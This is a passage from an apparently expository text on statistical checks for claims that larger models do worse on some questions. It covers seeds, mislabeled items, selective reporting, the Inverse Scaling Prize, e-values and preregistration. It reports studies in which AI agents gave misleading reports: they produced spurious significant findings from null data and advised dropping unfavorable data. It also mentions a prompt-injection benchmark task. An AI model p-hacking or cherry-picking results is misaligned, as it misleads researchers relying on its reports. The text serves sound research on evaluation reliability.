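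Zhong and colleagues conclude that two seeds would have been enough to show that declining questions exist, which would have saved 80% of their pretraining compute. Using only two seeds is risky for training recipes that sometimes fail. The theorem is about the average over many repetitions of the experiment, and a single experiment with two seeds can be far from that average. Suppose one of two large runs fails on 20% of the questions, all of which the other three runs get right. The observed difference on those questions is −0.5. The mixed difference is −0.5 for half the possible groupings and +0.5 for the rest, so the "lower bound" at that threshold is 10%, even if the next ten large runs would all succeed. With ten seeds, one failed run changes a question's difference by only 0.1, which is too little to matter at a threshold of −0.4. Resampling the pretrained models would also show how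 much the bound depends on a few of them.

### Wrong labels among the declining questions

A wrong answer key can produce what looks exactly like an instance-level reversal, because a model that learns the right answer is then marked wrong. Zhong and colleagues therefore inspected questions that Mini almost always got right and Large almost always got wrong (a difference of −0.9 or below). The first author judged 100 questions per task, about half from this group and half from the rest of the data, without knowing which were which.

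| Task | Correct labels, declining | Correct labels, other | Wrong labels, declining | Wrong labels, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 66% | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| QQP | 60% | 87% | 10% | 1% |
| SST-2 | 55% | 88% | 10% | 0% |

The remaining labels were debatable, or the annotator was unsure. The second author repeated the exercise with similar results. Bad labels are clearly more common among the declining questions, but they don't explain all of the declines. If we keep only the 66% of MNLI cases with clearly correct labels, about 0.6% of all questions still decline almost completely, though chance would produce almost none. The inspection did not cover the milder declines that make up most of the 3.87%. Zhong and colleagues read the correctly labeled cases and found no pattern.

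Experiments with images also suggest that real instance-level reversals exist. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,000 images on which image classifiers did worse as their general accuracy improved. To avoid mislabeled images, the researchers kept only those that a separate, pretrained model classified correctly. As accuracy on the standard test rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these images fell by about 20 points. The decline also appeared in an architecture that had not been used to select the images. It disappeared in pretrained models, which makes it more surprising that Zhong and colleagues found declines in their BERT models, all of which were pretrained.

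A question can be flawed in ways other than having a wrong label. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for questions whose results correlate poorly or negatively with results on the rest of the test. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks and found real flaws in up to 84% of them. In one math problem, the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) also identifies questions with no single best answer, and labels that reward following a construction rule over giving the better response.

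Researchers should inspect the questions these screening methods flag rather than delete them automatically. Truong and colleagues assume that one underlying ability explains performance on the whole test, so better models should do better on every valid question. A question with a real reversal violates that assumption, so automatic deletion would remove it along with the faulty ones.

### Generative models

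Few developers release several training runs of a generative model at each size, so studies of individual questions usually rely on one trained copy. Across their 375 reported reversals, Saxena and colleagues count 4,342 questions, out of 29,386, that a smaller vision-language model got right and a larger one got wrong. Each model answered each question once in the main evaluation, and the study has no baseline for how many questions one training run would get right and another of the same size would get wrong.

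Comparing many models inflates a count like this. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, considers ten models that each have a 10% chance of solving a question. If their answers are independent, at least one succeeds 65% of the time. The largest InternVL3.5 model has seven smaller relatives, any of which could get a question right by chance.

Research on model updates has the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies "negative flips", questions that an old version gets right and a new one gets wrong. It uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the flips are reproducible. But another training run of the new version might have answered those questions correctly. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when an update brought a smaller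 overall gain. This is partly arithmetic. If exactly one of the two versions is right on 10% of questions, a 2-point gain implies 4% negative flips and a 6-point gain implies 2%.

Asking each question repeatedly gives a better comparison of two particular models. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but Qwen 3 did "reliably" worse on 12.7% of the questions and reliably better on 15.3%. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, comparing one greedy answer per question missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it flagged were not reliable.

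This definition of reliable is too generous for some questions, because a change of only two correct answers in ten counts as reliable. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores will differ by two or more about half the time. Most of the Qwen changes were much larger, with a median of nine answers in ten, so this kind of noise can explain few of them.

Cacioli's check against chance appears to swap the two versions' complete sets of answers on randomly chosen questions. Each swap turns a real improvement into an equally large decline, so the check can show whether declines outnumber improvements but not whether the declines are noise. The mixed-group baseline, which puts five answers from each version in each group, would be a better check.

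The baseline would also help interpret results such as those in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026). Two Nemotron models, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, answered each of 500 math problems 30 times, and both averaged 96.1%. The smaller model did better on 41 problems and the larger one on 46. A lead could be as small as one answer out of 30, and each model was inconsistent on about 65 problems, so many of the 41 may not be real reversals.

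Repeated answers from one finished model are independent draws, so the theorem applies directly to a claim about two particular models. For a claim about a recipe, the answers aren't independent, because those from the same training run share its seed, just as the fine-tuning runs shared a pretrained model. Researchers would need several training runs at each size and would have to reduce each run's answers to one right-or-wrong outcome per question, for example by majority vote. MultiBERTs has only one model size, so it can't support this test, but PolyPythias could on tasks that its small models can do.

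## Selective reporting and replication on fresh data

Correcting for multiple tests requires knowing how many tests were run. Saxena and colleagues reported that they made 10,434 comparisons, so readers can correct for them. Many reversals are reported without such a count, and the best remedy in those cases is to test the claim again on data that weren't used to produce it.

### Three ways to select a decline

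Openly searching for declines does little harm if the report includes the searches that found none. Gema and colleagues designed tasks on which they hoped longer reasoning would hurt performance. They also reported where it didn't: four arithmetic benchmarks, most of the existing inverse scaling tasks they tried, and three sets of counting questions with distractions from unrelated subjects. Readers can therefore see that such declines are uncommon on standard tests.

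An analysis chosen after seeing the results is hard to correct for. A researcher might leave out the smallest model because its training was unusual, or ignore answers in the wrong format. Either choice may be defensible, but the researcher might not have made it if the curve had already been falling. Five independent ways of analyzing a flat task give at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time. Real analyses overlap, so the true figure is lower, but nobody can calculate it without knowing what the researcher would have tried if the results had been different.

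Unpublished null results can mislead readers even if every study is sound. If 20 teams each test one flat task for a decline at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will find a decline by chance. If only the teams that find one publish, the literature will contain careful studies with false results, and no correction within those studies can fix this.

### The winner's curse

The most extreme of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose that model size has no effect on any of 100 independent tasks, and that each measured change has a standard error of 3 points. The largest apparent decline will average about 2.5 standard errors, or 7.5 points. If that task is retested with fresh errors, the expected change is zero, and a decline of 7.5 points or more would recur only about 6 times in 1,000.

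The retest has to resample every source of noise, including the training seeds. If half of the variance behind those 3 points comes from seeds and half from questions, the task with the largest decline will tend to be one on which the larger model's training run was unlucky or the smaller model's was lucky. Testing the same two models on new questions would still show an average decline of about 3.8 points. The average would fall to zero only if the retest also used new training runs.

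Real declines also shrink on retest. If true changes vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 3 points around zero, half of the variance in the measured changes is real, and a measured decline of 7.5 points corresponds to an average true decline of 3.75. If the tasks improve by 4 points on average, the best estimate is a decline of only 1.75. So a smaller decline on retest is not a failed replication. But a retest with the same standard error would miss a true decline of 3.75 points about two times in three. If the error comes entirely from the choice of questions, using four times as many questions would raise the chance of detecting that decline to 80%.

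Researchers should also analyze the retest separately. Averaging a selected decline of 7.5 points with a retest result of zero gives a decline of 3.75 points, with a nominal standard error of 2.1 and a one-sided p-value of 0.04. The false decline would look significant even though the retest showed no decline.

Selection can hide declines as well. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) studies developers who tune and score a system on the same questions. Reporting the winner's score made some near ties and weak regressions look like gains. Tuning only one of two models can also create a reversal. The best of ten equally good prompts will score about 1.5 standard deviations above its true level, so trying ten prompts on the smaller model and one on the larger gives the smaller model an unfair advantage.

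*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) applies the same caution to searches for the kinds of questions a model gets wrong. In one test of 160 questions, the error rate was 65% on questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the rest. The paper recommends checking such patterns on held-out questions and against decoys, which show how large a difference the search would find by chance.

### Evidence of selective reporting

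The clearest recent evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare anonymous answers from two models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

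Each of those scores had a margin of error of about 20 points. If 27 equally good versions had independent errors of that size, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. This is only an illustration, because Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's private versions, some of which may really have been better. More than half of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

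Outsiders can still estimate how much hidden selection it would take to undermine a result. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighboring models on another leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant even assuming its developer had tested only one version. One of the other three leads would no longer be significant if the developer had picked the best of three versions.

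The significance of a reversal also depends on how many comparisons it was picked from. Counting only item noise, the BLINK gap has a p-value of 0.008. At the 0.05 level, it would still be significant as the largest of six independent comparisons, but not of seven. Yang and Chen show that testing similar versions of a model gives fewer chances of a lucky result than testing the same number of independent ones. In their examples, 27 related versions were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones.

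Companies also choose which benchmarks to report. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) checked the main results tables of four developers for seven benchmarks that test whether a model can use information from anywhere in a long text. The tables included none of the 28 possible scores, compared with 20 of 28 for seven benchmarks of coding and agent tasks.

However, developers may omit a score for reasons other than a poor result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers of leading models have stopped reporting MMLU, on which several models score above 90%, and that cost or strategy can also explain an omission. The only way to find out whether a missing score hides a decline is to run the benchmark.

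Research papers often leave out information readers need to judge a result. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audited papers that used a language model to compare AI systems. Only about a fifth of the eligible papers disclosed any replication, and fewer than half reported uncertainty. These omissions make selective reporting hard to detect, though they don't prove that it occurred.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

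The Inverse Scaling Prize, held in 2022, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse, and tested submissions on models that entrants could not use. McKenzie and colleagues, who ran it, asked entrants for at least 300 examples, an argument for the task's importance, and a plot of results from GPT-3 models of several sizes. They also supplied software for testing tasks on three public model families. Entrants could discard any number of failed ideas before submitting one that worked, so the plots on their own were weak evidence.

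Reviewers judged the strength of the decline, how many model families showed it, and the task's importance, novelty and coverage. A task could win only if it showed a decline on the private models, which came from Anthropic and DeepMind. Another criterion was whether the decline would reappear if someone rebuilt the task from its description, to guard against hand-picked examples. Crowd workers checked a sample of each winning task and agreed with at least 98% of the answers, so wrong labels are an unlikely cause of the declines.

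The first round had 50 entries and four winners. Entrants then received their results on the private models and could revise their tasks for the second round, which had 49 entries and seven more winners. The private models were no longer completely fresh for any revised task. All eleven winners received third prizes. No entry earned a higher one, mainly because none had shown convincingly that the failure would matter in practice.

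The table lists the winners and their results in two later studies. Wei and colleagues tested PaLM models with 1 billion to 540 billion parameters. Gema and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini reasoned on nine of the tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | PaLM, with size | Reasoning models, with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat text exactly, errors included | U-shaped | Rising |
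| Memo Trap | End a famous quote with a different word | U-shaped | Rising, except Claude |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Falling | Flat or rising |
| Prompt Injection | Ignore a later instruction hidden in the input | Falling | Not tested |
| Modus Tollens | Infer that P is false from "if P then Q" and "not Q" | U-shaped | Flat, above 98% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeated pattern | Falling | Flat or rising |
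| NeQA | Answer questions containing "not" | U-shaped | Flat |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | U-shaped | Not tested |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that would help answer a question | Falling | Flat |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | U-shaped | Nearly flat |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples with repeated answers | Rising | Nearly flat |

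### Chance findings and trends that turn around

Most winning tasks got worse with size in the majority of model families, so the U-shaped curves are not failed replications. If a task had won only because of luck with a few models, other models in the same size range should show no decline.

PaLM was an even fresher test because its results came out after the contest had ended. On ten of the eleven tasks, its performance fell over at least part of the range. Seven of the 24 possible orders of four scores fall steadily or fall and then rise, so if size had no effect, we would expect only about three such tasks. The eleven results aren't independent, since they all come from the same four models, but they are much easier to explain if most of the declines were real. The decline on Repetitive Algebra is the least certain. Performance fell with size in three families but rose in PaLM, so the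 decline may depend on the training recipe.

PaLM's largest model was trained with over four times as much computation as any model in the contest, so its recoveries show only that some declines stop at larger scale. Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. In Sig Figs, for example, a small model guesses, a medium one rounds competently but to the wrong kind of place, and a large one follows the instruction. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

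The recoveries need the same scrutiny as the declines, since each depends heavily on a single very large model. The recovery on Hindsight Neglect has independent support, because accuracy fell across several GPT-3 models and then reached 100% with GPT-4. Other recoveries were incomplete. McKenzie and colleagues note that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA.

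The results for longer reasoning provide little evidence on either question. Gema and colleagues varied how long finished models reasoned, not their size, and the models were already close to perfect on several tasks. Their experiment shows that performance on a task can decline with model size without declining with reasoning length. The one exception was Claude Sonnet 4 on Memo Trap, where accuracy dropped when the model started using extended reasoning and then stayed level as it reasoned longer.

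### When an AI agent does the searching

AI agents can now run many analyses in the time a person needs for one. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. They sometimes corrected for multiple tests, but this did not solve the problem because they had used the same data to choose which tests to correct for.

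Agents behave similarly in practical work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that some agents advised experimenters to remove days with unfavorable readings. In a scaling study, the equivalent would be dropping an inconvenient checkpoint. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested automated research systems, whose choice of which experiment to report depended strongly on test scores, even when training and validation scores favored a different one.

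One advantage of an agent over a human analyst is that researchers can reset it and run it again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct an agent's p-value, u. They apply its chosen analysis to many smaller samples of the data and separate those with a p-value of u or less from the rest. They then run the agent from the start on samples from both groups. Let a₁ be how often it picks the same analysis in the favorable group, and a₀ how often it does so in the other group. The corrected value is

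**corrected p = u × a₁ / [u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀]**

If the uncorrected p-value u is 0.03 and the agent picks the analysis 60% of the time on favorable samples but only 20% of the time on others, the corrected p-value is 0.085. If the agent picks the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value doesn't change. In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to about 5%. It works only if the agent picks the same analysis reasonably often and behaves similarly on smaller samples. It also can't account for a person who rewrites the agent's instructions after seeing the results.

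### E-values and the e-BH procedure

When an agent can collect new data as it searches, e-values offer another solution. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds, so a large e-value is evidence that the null is false.

To test whether a larger model is worse than a smaller one, a researcher could take the questions that only one of them answers correctly and, starting from 1, multiply a running total by 1.2 when the smaller model is right and by 0.8 when the larger one is. If the models are equally good, the average multiplier is 1. After 40 questions that favor the smaller model and 20 that favor the larger, the total, called an e-value, is 1.2⁴⁰ × 0.8²⁰, or about 16.9.

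Under the null hypothesis, the chance that this total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many questions the researcher adds. Ordinary p-values lack this guarantee. Someone who checks after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will get a false positive about 14% of the time. The guarantee reduces power somewhat, since a split of 40 to 20 has a one-sided p-value of 0.007 but an e-value below 20.

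Researchers can also convert a p-value into an e-value with the formula κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that they choose beforehand. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and 0.0001 becomes 50. Researchers can multiply e-values from successive batches of new data.

The e-BH procedure is the counterpart of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values. With K hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of α, the researcher sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank k for which

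**e-value at rank k ≥ K / (k × α)**

Every result from rank 1 to rank k counts as a discovery. With ten hypotheses and α = 0.1, the first four cutoffs are 100, 50, 33 and 25. If the four largest e-values are 120, 60, 30 and 26 and the rest are small, all four count as discoveries because the fourth exceeds its cutoff, even though the third does not.

If R results pass e-BH, each has an e-value of at least K/(Rα). Each false discovery adds 1/R to the false share of discoveries, and 1/R is at most α/K times its e-value. There are at most K true nulls, each with an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α. Expected values add however the tests depend on each other, so e-BH works even when hypotheses share models and questions.

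When an agent invents its own hypotheses, nobody knows in advance how many it will test (K). If the agent stopped as soon as it had a lucky result, K would be small and the cutoff too lenient. Setting a high maximum for K beforehand is safe, but it makes discoveries harder if the agent tests far fewer hypotheses than the maximum.

### A test of reliable discovery

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes DISCO, a method that adjusts to the number of hypotheses tested. In each round, an agent picks or invents a hypothesis about another model's behavior and sends that model new prompts. DISCO converts the resulting p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into the hypothesis's running product. It stops testing a hypothesis once the product reaches 50 or after three rounds.

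In the stricter version, when the agent chooses what to test next, it sees only which of three broad ranges the total is in, and not the other model's answers. This limits how much a lucky result can influence the number of hypotheses tested, so DISCO can run e-BH with the actual number after a small adjustment to α.

The experiments covered two text tasks and three image tasks. In one text task, the agent looked for dishes whose recipes came out longer in French than in English. In one image task, it looked for prompts that led an image model to draw mostly right-handed people. To check each discovery, Madras and colleagues sent 100 new prompts to the same model. The table gives average results per search on the text tasks, with a target false discovery rate of 10%.

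| Method | Patterns reported | Confirmed on new prompts | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about its own behavior | 7.5 | 1.0 | 93% |
| Investigator agent using its own judgment | 7.5 | 4.0 | 27% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2% |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | Below 1% |

(The last column uses the whole distribution of p-values from the new prompts, so it doesn't exactly match the share of patterns that failed a single test.)

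Adding e-BH to the agents' existing methods made them much more reliable, but they found 36% fewer true patterns on average. DISCO found more true patterns on average than any of those methods, even when they ran without e-BH. On the image tasks, one method still had an average false discovery rate of 19% after e-BH, nearly twice the target. Madras and colleagues suggest that some of its hypotheses were not properly testable.

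An agent could search for reversals in the same way, using hypotheses such as "the larger model is worse at reading rotated maps". It would need new questions for every round, which a fixed benchmark can't provide. The guarantee would also apply only to the particular models it tested.

### The order of replication

Researchers can put a decline they found by searching through four further tests, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. Before each test, they should set the measure and the smallest decline that counts.

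| What is new | If the decline returns | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Chance in the original questions is an unlikely cause | It was chance, or specific to those questions |
| Seeds | One unusual training run is an unlikely cause | It belonged to particular runs |
| Model families | A quirk of one recipe is an unlikely cause | It may be real but specific to that recipe |
| Larger scale | The decline extends over a wider range | The trend has turned, but the earlier decline still stands |

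New questions should be based on a written description of the task, preferably by someone who hasn't seen which original questions produced the decline. If a template generated the originals, the new set should also vary the template, since a quirk in the wording would otherwise carry over. For a claim about two released models, a test on new questions is the only one needed.

A claim about a training recipe has to be tested on new seeds. Researchers who can't afford to train models may have to skip that step and test other model families, as the Inverse Scaling Prize did. Each family involves new training runs, so a decline that appears in many families is unlikely to come from a few unlucky seeds. But it doesn't show that the decline is reliable within any one recipe, and a failure to replicate is hard to interpret because both the seed and the recipe changed.

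A test at larger scale comes last because it checks whether a decline continues. A recovery there limits how far anyone can extrapolate the decline, but it doesn't undo one that has already passed the other tests. On Sig Figs, several families fell well below chance within the range tested, while PaLM recovered strongly at its largest size. These results support the claim that many families get worse at the task over a certain range, but not that even larger models will do worse still.

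## Preregistration and the arguments over it

Preregistration lets readers check that researchers chose their measure and smallest meaningful decline before running a replication. Before the results exist, the researchers deposit their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis with a third party that records the date. Medical researchers have long registered clinical trials this way, and psychologists took up the practice after many of their published findings failed to replicate. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, urged researchers in natural language processing (NLP) to do the same. They searched the field's main archive and found only four papers that mentioned preregistration.

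### What a researcher commits to

A researcher who preregisters a study promises to follow the registered plan as closely as possible and to report and explain every departure from it. Preregistration applies to confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance. Exploratory research, which looks for patterns that might suggest a hypothesis, does not need it. A p-value has its usual meaning only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like, and a dated plan is evidence of that.

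Researchers can keep a preregistered plan private for up to four years on the Open Science Framework and indefinitely on AsPredicted, two popular preregistration sites. Someone can therefore register a study, find no decline, and publish neither the result nor the plan. A registered report prevents this because a journal reviews the plan before the experiments begin and promises to publish the study whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers may also catch a design flaw before anyone pays for the training runs. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) point out that registered reports are harder to arrange, because a journal has to find qualified reviewers, while preregistration only requires someone to timestamp the plan.

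Some researchers use their own records instead. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the team stored its predictions, prompts and grading scripts in Git, which keeps a history of changes to files. The team's rule is never to edit the original file, even after finding a mistake in it. Git is convenient, but people can rewrite a repository's history before making it public, so an outside time stamp is stronger evidence.

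### A sample plan for a reversal claim

The following hypothetical plan tests whether larger models do worse than smaller ones trained with the same recipe, on three tasks where earlier work suggested a decline.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | Models trained with this recipe do worse on these tasks at 1.4 billion parameters than at 410 million |
| Tasks | Repeating a misquotation exactly, ending a famous quote with a given wrong word, and breaking a repeated pattern; 2,000 new questions for each, by a writer who has not seen the earlier results |
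| Models | Both sizes train on the same text, for the same number of tokens, with the same learning-rate schedule |
| Seeds | Ten new runs per size, treated as unpaired |
| Checkpoint rule | The last checkpoint, after the learning rate has reached its lowest value; the average of the last five goes in an appendix |
| Prompt | One fixed wording with no worked examples, printed in full |
| Metric | Share of exactly correct answers; the probability of the correct answer goes beside it |
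| Smallest decline of interest | 2 points |
| Test | A confidence interval for the average decline, from resampling runs and questions together |
| Family of comparisons | The three tasks, with a 98.3% interval for each, so that all three are right at least 95% of the time |
| Exclusions | None for low scores; unreadable answers count as wrong; a run that stops because of a hardware fault restarts with the same seed |
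| Success | The whole interval lies above a 2-point decline |
| Failure | The whole interval lies below a 2-point decline; anything else is inconclusive |
| Earlier trials | Every prompt, model and task that the team has already tried |

Before training the models, the researcher should also calculate what the plan can detect. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds, and that the choice of questions contributes a standard error of 0.7 points to the difference. The total standard error is √(1.5²/10 + 1.5²/10 + 0.7²), or about 0.97 points, and a 98.3% interval extends 2.3 points on either side of the estimate. The observed decline would have to exceed 4.3 points to count as a success, and a true decline of about 5.1 points would have an 80% chance of meeting that threshold. If model size had no effect on a task's scores, the result would count as a failure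 of the claim only about 37% of the time and would otherwise be inconclusive. Raising that 37% to 80% would take about 25 runs per size and 5,000 questions per task.

A registered test can also be nearly impossible to pass. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) describes a registered study of how small language models link words to objects, with five seeds for each of nine combinations of training conditions. One hypothesis passes only if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares pairs of results, is significant at the 5% level in all nine. With five pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.031 for a one-sided test and 0.063 for a two-sided one. The hypothesis therefore can't pass a two-sided test, and it can pass a one-sided test only if all five seeds give results in the predicted direction in every combination.

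Setting a minimum effect prevents researchers from declaring success over a trivial difference. In *Externalise the Memory* (2026), a study of where a robot's experience should be stored, the main hypothesis required both statistical significance and an improvement of at least 10 percentage points. The team registered these criteria before training anything and described the result that would refute its claim.

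### Exploration and changes of plan

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, present the debate as a dialogue between a supporter, Zeny, and a skeptic, Socart. Socart worries that registration will favor confirmatory work. He cites a study that found multilingual BERT could transfer what it learned from one language to another, and did so best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have predicted every pattern that turned out to matter. Zeny answers that exploratory studies would not need to register. Socart replies that if registration becomes a badge of honor, supervisors will steer their students away from exploration.

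Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, that labeling exploratory work as exploratory protects it. A surprising result reported as a surprise and then confirmed in a registered study is more credible than one presented as expected all along. That argument is right about the evidence but doesn't fully answer Socart's worry about careers. Many of the known reversals came from open-ended searches like the Inverse Scaling Prize, and there would be fewer to confirm if journals rewarded only registered predictions. Researchers can avoid most of this conflict by searching freely and then registering the follow-up study.

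Socart also defends researchers who change their minds. In one example, Ann and Bob both expect one technique to beat its rivals, and both find that another works better. Ann publishes her result as though she had predicted it, while Bob tries more datasets until his preferred technique wins. Bob's conduct is worse, and a rule that forbids Ann to change her hypothesis might tempt her to do what Bob did. Zeny would let Ann relabel her study as exploratory, and Søgaard and colleagues adopt this solution.

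Researchers can also amend a plan openly. Hofman and colleagues propose two forms. Researchers complete the first before training a model, and it covers the question, data, metric and baselines. They complete the second after the model is final but before anyone opens the test data, and it has space for changes to the original answers. Six doctoral students tried the forms while building models to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. One had registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the average, later decided that the most common answer would be better, and kept to the plan anyway. Five of the students saw benefits. But three, when asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, described steps that involved using the test data again, so researchers who use the forms still need to understand why test data should be used only once.

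Vaccaro suggests writing some changes into the plan as conditional rules. For example, if accuracy in a pilot is above 90%, the researcher will switch to a harder set of questions already prepared. Unplanned changes are harder to judge, because their effect on the evidence depends on what the researcher knew at the time. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) registered a 70-billion-parameter model as the main target of one experiment and an 8-billion-parameter model as a check on scale. The researchers ran out of money and tested only the smaller one. The paper reports that they made this decision before the experiment had produced any numbers, and that the registered hypothesis remained untested. If they had presented the smaller model as the main test without disclosing the change, readers could not have known whether the larger one had given disappointing results.

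*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives analysis choices made after measuring the models, but before running the tests, a lower status than registered ones. An appendix identifies registered predictions that the paper leaves out. The plan for *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) was stricter. Any recorded deviation reduced every claim to "descriptive only", and the researchers applied this rule to their own study. The rule is easy to enforce, but it treats a minor hardware change the same as a change of metric. For a reversal claim, it makes more sense to report the registered analysis first, then the amended one, with a note on what the researcher had seen before making the change.

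### Secret trial runs and public benchmarks

Preregistration is less convincing if the researcher could have run the experiment beforehand. Socart imagines Hippocrates examining wounded soldiers with two theories in mind, seeing which one fits, and then registering only that theory. Language models make it very easy to run an experiment before registering it. Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubted that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

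Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion. Expense no longer limits how many versions of an experiment people can try, so something else has to. Vaccaro's template therefore includes questions about how many prompts and models the researcher tested during development and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. A dishonest researcher can still lie, but making a specific false statement is riskier than saying nothing, especially if the researcher also has to share the raw outputs.

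This objection is weaker against a plan to train models with new seeds than against a plan to test existing models, because secretly training twenty models takes far more computing than secretly testing two released ones. If some runs predate the plan, it helps to list them. The plan for *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) lists three training runs as complete before registration and ten as later additions, so readers can check whether the ten later runs alone support the same conclusion.

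Public benchmarks raise a related problem. Socart argues that if researchers must register before anyone collects the data, each dataset can support only one registered study. Van Miltenburg and colleagues distinguish test questions, models' answers and any human ratings of those answers. They consider registration worthwhile even if the questions are public, as long as the answers and scores don't exist yet. Zeny adds that it would be healthy if registration led people to write more new test sets.

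The scores that show a reversal have often been published before anyone registers a prediction. Anyone who has read about the BLINK gap can "predict" that the larger Molmo model will do worse on BLINK, so registering that prediction would add nothing. A useful prediction has to be about new questions, new training runs or new models. For *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of how different models represent the same things, the researchers fixed their plans before downloading the weights of three model families, and made their predictions before calculating any cross-model scores for the new models. That is better than predicting after seeing the scores, but the models were already public, so readers have to trust the researchers' account and their file dates.

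Socart also warns that registration could make people more stubborn, since a researcher who has publicly predicted a result may work harder to find it. Negative results are also harder to establish, because one good example can show that a technique sometimes helps, while showing that it never helps would require trying it everywhere. For the same reason, nobody can show that no recipe ever gets worse with size. A negative result is more useful when it is a narrow claim with a threshold, such as "this recipe declines by less than 2 points on this task," which an experiment can establish.

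Søgaard and colleagues conclude that preregistration is worthwhile only where a false positive could do serious harm, because researchers in their field can usually repeat each other's experiments quickly. They suggest that pretraining very large models might be an exception, because few others can afford to repeat it. Claims of reversals in large models often fall under that exception, and can also influence decisions about which models to build.

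### Registering for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to guard against p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the analysis on the first eligible model released. Because that model doesn't exist yet at registration, nobody can run secret trials on it before registering. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, and it should also cover what happens if the model gives too many invalid answers or belongs to an entirely new family.

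Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect. In one, a model labeled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so presumably none were written by AI. In the other, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs in the full dataset. A hypothetical dishonest researcher wants to report that AI wrote some of the reviews, or that people ate less on the second day.

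That researcher can choose among 11 configurations, which vary the prompt, the randomness of the answers, and whether the model sees one item at a time or ten. A configuration counts as a successful hack if the model labels at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picks the second day at least 53% of the time. Thomas and colleagues tried all 11 on 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They registered the procedure on March 25, 2026. The confirmatory test used xAI's Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterward, and five later models served as follow-ups. The table combines all 20 models, except in its last row. The fourth row is calculated from the published results.

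| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
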